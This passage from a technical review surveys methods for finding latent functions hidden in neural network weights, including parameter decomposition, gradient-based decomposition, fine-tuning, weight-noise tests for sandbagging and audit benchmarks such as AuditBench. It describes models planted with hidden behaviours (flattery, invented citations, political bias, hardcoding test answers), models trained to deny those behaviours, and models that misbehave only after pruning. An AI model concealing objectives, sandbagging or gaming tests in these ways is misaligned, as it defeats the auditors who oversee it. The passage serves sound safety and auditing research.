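Tools that read activations depend on what the network does with particular inputs. A function that is silent on those inputs is still present in the weights, so tools that read weights seem more promising. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains the reasoning behind parameter decomposition: if training puts mechanisms into the weights, researchers should look for them there.

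*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first such method, in which every part was as large as the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the parts much smaller and recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then applied a stronger version to a language model with 67 million parameters. It writes each weight matrix W as

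W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a simple part that measures how strongly the incoming activations point in the direction v and adds a proportional amount of u to the output. The remainder, Δ, is whatever the parts leave out. A helper network assigns each part an importance g between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. If g is 0, removing the part there, fully or partly, should not affect the model's output. The remainder's importance is always 0.

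To test these importances, the method multiplies each part by a number m between g and 1, multiplies Δ by any number between 0 and 1, and compares the resulting model's predictions with the original's. Unlike the masks in earlier examples, these can take fractional values and apply to parts that may spread across many weights. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it measures | What it encourages |
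|---|---|---|
| Adversarial error | Change in the predictions under the most damaging masks that a search can find | Parts with low importance really are removable |
| Random error | The same, under randomly drawn masks | The same |
| Importance | The sum of gᵖ, for a fixed power p above zero | Few parts needed at each position |
| Frequency | gᵖ × log₂(1 + the part's total gᵖ over the batch), summed | Parts that each do one job |
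| Remainder | The squared size of Δ | Parts that add up to nearly all of W |

The frequency term is the least obvious. With p = 1, a part that is fully important at eight positions has a penalty of 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25. Two parts that cover four positions each have a total penalty of 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 19, so the term pushes the method toward splitting a part that does two separate jobs.

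Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 had more than negligible average importance. The model used about 205 of these at each position. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to opening brackets or to the first character of an emoticon.

### Where a decomposition puts an unused function

If two parts cancel each other, Bushnaq and colleagues explain, the method should count both as important, because removing only one changes the output. Suppose that the two copies of b in the cancelled network are separate parts with masks m₂ and m₃. The output is then

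0.8 + 0.2(m₂ − m₃)

Random masks change it by about 0.07 on average. An adversary would set one mask to 1 and the other to 0, which changes it by 0.2. To avoid this error, the method would have to mark both copies as important, and the inspector would see two parts that carry b for no apparent purpose.

But the method also determines how the weights are divided, and a different division avoids the penalty. One part can hold the incoming weights of both b units, so that a mask always scales the two copies equally. Another can hold both of their output weights, so that its effect depends only on the difference between the copies. That difference is zero under every mask, so either part can be scaled down by any amount without changing the output. Both parts have an importance of zero on every input, which the objective rewards. An exactly cancelled function could therefore end up among the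 parts that the method labels unused. If the two copies came from different layers, no single part could contain both sets of incoming weights, and the method would have to mark at least one of them as important.

The method does no better with the silent function. With the offset of −10, removing any share of the unit's other weights leaves its output at zero. Those weights therefore have no importance on any input, and the method can put them either in the remainder or in one of the roughly 29,000 parts that its language model almost never used. Penalizing the remainder's size does not help, because an unused part can absorb the weights without increasing total importance. An inspector could still look through the unused parts, but the objective does not make them simple to interpret or show what they would do if something activated them.

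Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) deliberately use the remainder this way in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Their method explains only how a model handles chosen inputs, and leaves in the remainder every mechanism that those inputs do not use. When the chosen text was CSS, the language that sets the style of web pages, the method needed about 7 per cent of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 parts. A model made only of those parts still predicted CSS much as the original did, but it failed on other languages, where it tended to repeat one word, such as "the" for English.

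In a larger model, the method isolated the parts that complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". When Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the output directions of two pairs of parts, the model swapped the two completions, while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is good evidence that the method finds real mechanisms on the inputs it studies. Because the method is this selective, it will not explain a function that appears on none of those inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that networks sometimes have several mechanisms for one task, and that a decomposition may lose the spare ones.

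*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) ties parts more closely to activations by defining a part's contribution as its importance multiplied by how strongly the incoming activations match its input direction. A part with zero importance contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so this version would also fail to describe a silent function.

### Unimportant parts that change everything

Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts do matter. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, random masks raised the average prediction error only from 2.71 to 2.84. Searching for damaging masks that left the important parts alone had a much larger effect. The difference from the original predictions, which is zero if they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320.

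A large difference in predictions may reflect damage to the model rather than a latent function. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should withstand every attack that searches for such differences, because the search can change the output by combining random interference from unused parts. A long enough search for a supermask can likewise build a behaviour that the weights did not contain.

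Masks that preserve a behaviour have the reverse problem. In one case, the model had to predict the closing bracket in "< u , v >". With masks set directly to the importance values, Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 parts that could make the prediction, but these failed completely when an adversary partly restored the deleted parts. The 14 parts were enough to produce the answer under one particular mask, while the whole model's calculation was much more complex. The researchers therefore doubt that subnetworks found by ordinary mask searches reflect how the whole network works.

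### Looking for directions that change the output

Local loss landscape decomposition splits gradients instead of weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, take an input x and the model's output y on another, randomly chosen input. They calculate

∇D(f(x; θ), y)

which lists how quickly the difference D between the two outputs changes with each weight. The method then learns a set of directions in weight space, a few of which are enough to reconstruct this list for any pair. Chrisman and colleagues call the directions subnetworks, but they are changes to the weights and not masks.

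This method could detect the cancelled function even when parameter decomposition marks it as unused. Raising both output weights on b by 0.1 changes the output by 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04, and this effect varies with b across inputs. The gradient is therefore not zero, although the output does not depend on b. For the silent unit, the gradient is exactly zero because the unit outputs nothing and stays off when its weights change slightly. The method assumes that many weights play no part in the model's response to a given input, and it cannot distinguish a useless weight from one that could be switched on later.

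In toy models, Chrisman and colleagues found directions that matched the known mechanisms. In a first attempt on a language model with 8 million parameters, they split one attention block into 100 directions. Most appeared to have a recognisable role, such as predicting "you" after "Thank", but the reconstruction error was 40 per cent.

### Changing the model and watching

Auditors can also alter a model to see whether new behavior appears. Fine-tuning has the best record among tests that alter the weights. It quickly revived both the plot twists that earlier fine-tuning had suppressed and many of the facts that a Llama model had supposedly unlearned.

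Suppose an auditor fine-tunes only the output weights of the cancelled network on examples of a + b. The weights on the two copies of b start at 1 and −1. Because both copies have the same activation, each step changes their weights by the same amount, and they end at 1.5 and −0.5. If both weights had started at zero, they would have ended at 0.5 and 0.5 after the same number of steps. Fast learning is therefore evidence that the network already computes b, but it does not show that the network had a finished function that something else was cancelling.

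Fine-tuning would not directly activate the silent unit. ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs, so the gradients for the unit's incoming weights are zero, and those for its outgoing weights are zero because the unit outputs zero. GELU, a smoother activation function that many language models use, has a slope of about 5 × 10⁻²¹ in magnitude at −9.8, which is too small to matter in practice. Training could still activate the unit by accident if it changed an earlier layer enough, or it could learn the same behaviour elsewhere in the network.

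Testing a model by adding noise to its weights requires no examples of the suspected function. Tice and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Noise normally lowers a model's score, so a rise suggests that the noise has disrupted something that was holding the model back. In the cancelled network, however, independent noise on the output weights lets through a fraction of b about equal to the relative error it causes in a. The test works best when noise disrupts the suppression more easily than the ability being suppressed, which isn't guaranteed. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would have to shift the silent unit's offset by about 90 standard deviations to activate the unit.

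A higher score after adding noise is also weaker evidence of hidden functionality than it first appeared. Random weight changes can raise the scores of ordinary models too, and the best single change to OLMo lost most of its gain on new questions. An auditor who tries many noise samples therefore needs fresh test questions and a comparison with models known to have no hidden functionality.

The simplest option is for auditors to run their ordinary tests on the pruned or rounded model that a company already plans to give users. This would have caught the Harry Potter text that came back after rounding to 4 bits. It would also expose models built to misbehave after pruning, provided the tests include inputs that trigger the misbehaviour. The same tests apply to any kind of latent function, because the pruning or rounding has already brought it out. However, anyone can later prune or round an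 open-weight model by a method that the auditors did not try.

### Audits with known answers

The best way to measure an auditor's ability is to plant a behaviour in a model and see whether the auditor can find it without being told what it is. In an early exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams found a language model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which access to the models' outputs alone was not enough to identify the underperforming models.

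Also in 2025, Bricken and colleagues made such tests repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, uses such an agent on a much more varied set of models. For the main tests, they trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses in each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

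| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Generating the user's turns, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. The helper model generated many varied prompts for each technique. Without the helper, the last three techniques did no better than chat alone, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

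Tools that read or change activations helped only with some models. For models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger training, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. Across all the tools, success averaged 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest.

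The agent can also fail to use evidence that a tool finds. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the agent identified a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs using chat alone, and in eight when it also had the autoencoder. Two techniques that used only prompts and outputs reached 15.

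None of these audits tests latent functions in the strict sense, because every planted behaviour appears on some inputs. The most successful tools in AuditBench work by finding better inputs, which would not help find a function that no input triggers. The planted behaviours also came from narrow fine-tuning, which Sheshadri and colleagues say may make them easier to find than behaviours that arise more diffusely.

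A strict audit could start from existing models. Guo and colleagues' networks have tasks hidden under keys, and Egashira and colleagues' language models look harmless until someone prunes them. Auditors would receive these models mixed with clean ones, but would not be told which were which or given the key or the pruning method. The clean models are essential because a mask search on them can also produce behaviours that the whole model never shows.

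### Models that are easier to inspect

Another approach is to train models whose weights are easier to read. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which most weights were zero from the start, so that each neuron had only a few connections. Pruning these models for simple tasks left small circuits, whose neurons often corresponded to recognisable concepts. For a given size, sparser models were less capable. Making the models larger eased this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

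A silent unit would be much easier to recognise if it had few connections. If a unit has an offset of −10 and three incoming weights of 1, and no input exceeds 1, the largest possible sum is −7 and the unit can never activate. With 3,000 incoming weights of 0.01, the largest possible sum is 20, so the calculation cannot rule out activation. A sparse network may still contain cancelled or assembled functions, but an inspector would have far fewer connections to trace. This advantage is an inference, since the OpenAI experiments studied tasks that the whole model performs.

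Gradient routing, a training method that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, masks gradients so that chosen examples update only a chosen region of the network. Developers can later delete that region to remove the ability learned from those examples. In experiments, the method confined abilities to their regions even when the developers had labelled only some of the relevant data. Developers must decide in advance which abilities to separate, so the method offers little protection against a function that nobody anticipated.

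The table summarises what each tool could reveal about the three kinds of latent function, assuming that no test input brings the function out.

| Tool | Cancelled | Silent | Assembled | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | No | No | No | Definition |
| Probes | Yes, if the auditor suspects the function | No | Only the parts | Tested on a wrapped ability; otherwise inferred |
| Sparse autoencoders | Possibly | No | Only the parts | Inferred |
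| J-lens | Only if the cancellation varies with context | No | Only the parts | Inferred |
| Parameter decomposition | Sometimes | Left among the unused weights | Only the parts | Inferred |
| Local loss landscape decomposition | Yes, in principle | No | Only the parts | Inferred |
| Fine-tuning | Often | Only by accident | May build the function itself | Tested on suppressed abilities; otherwise inferred |
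| Weight noise | If the suppression is fragile | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Mostly inferred |
| Testing the pruned or rounded model | If that change brings it out | If that change brings it out | If that change brings it out | Tested for rounding after unlearning |
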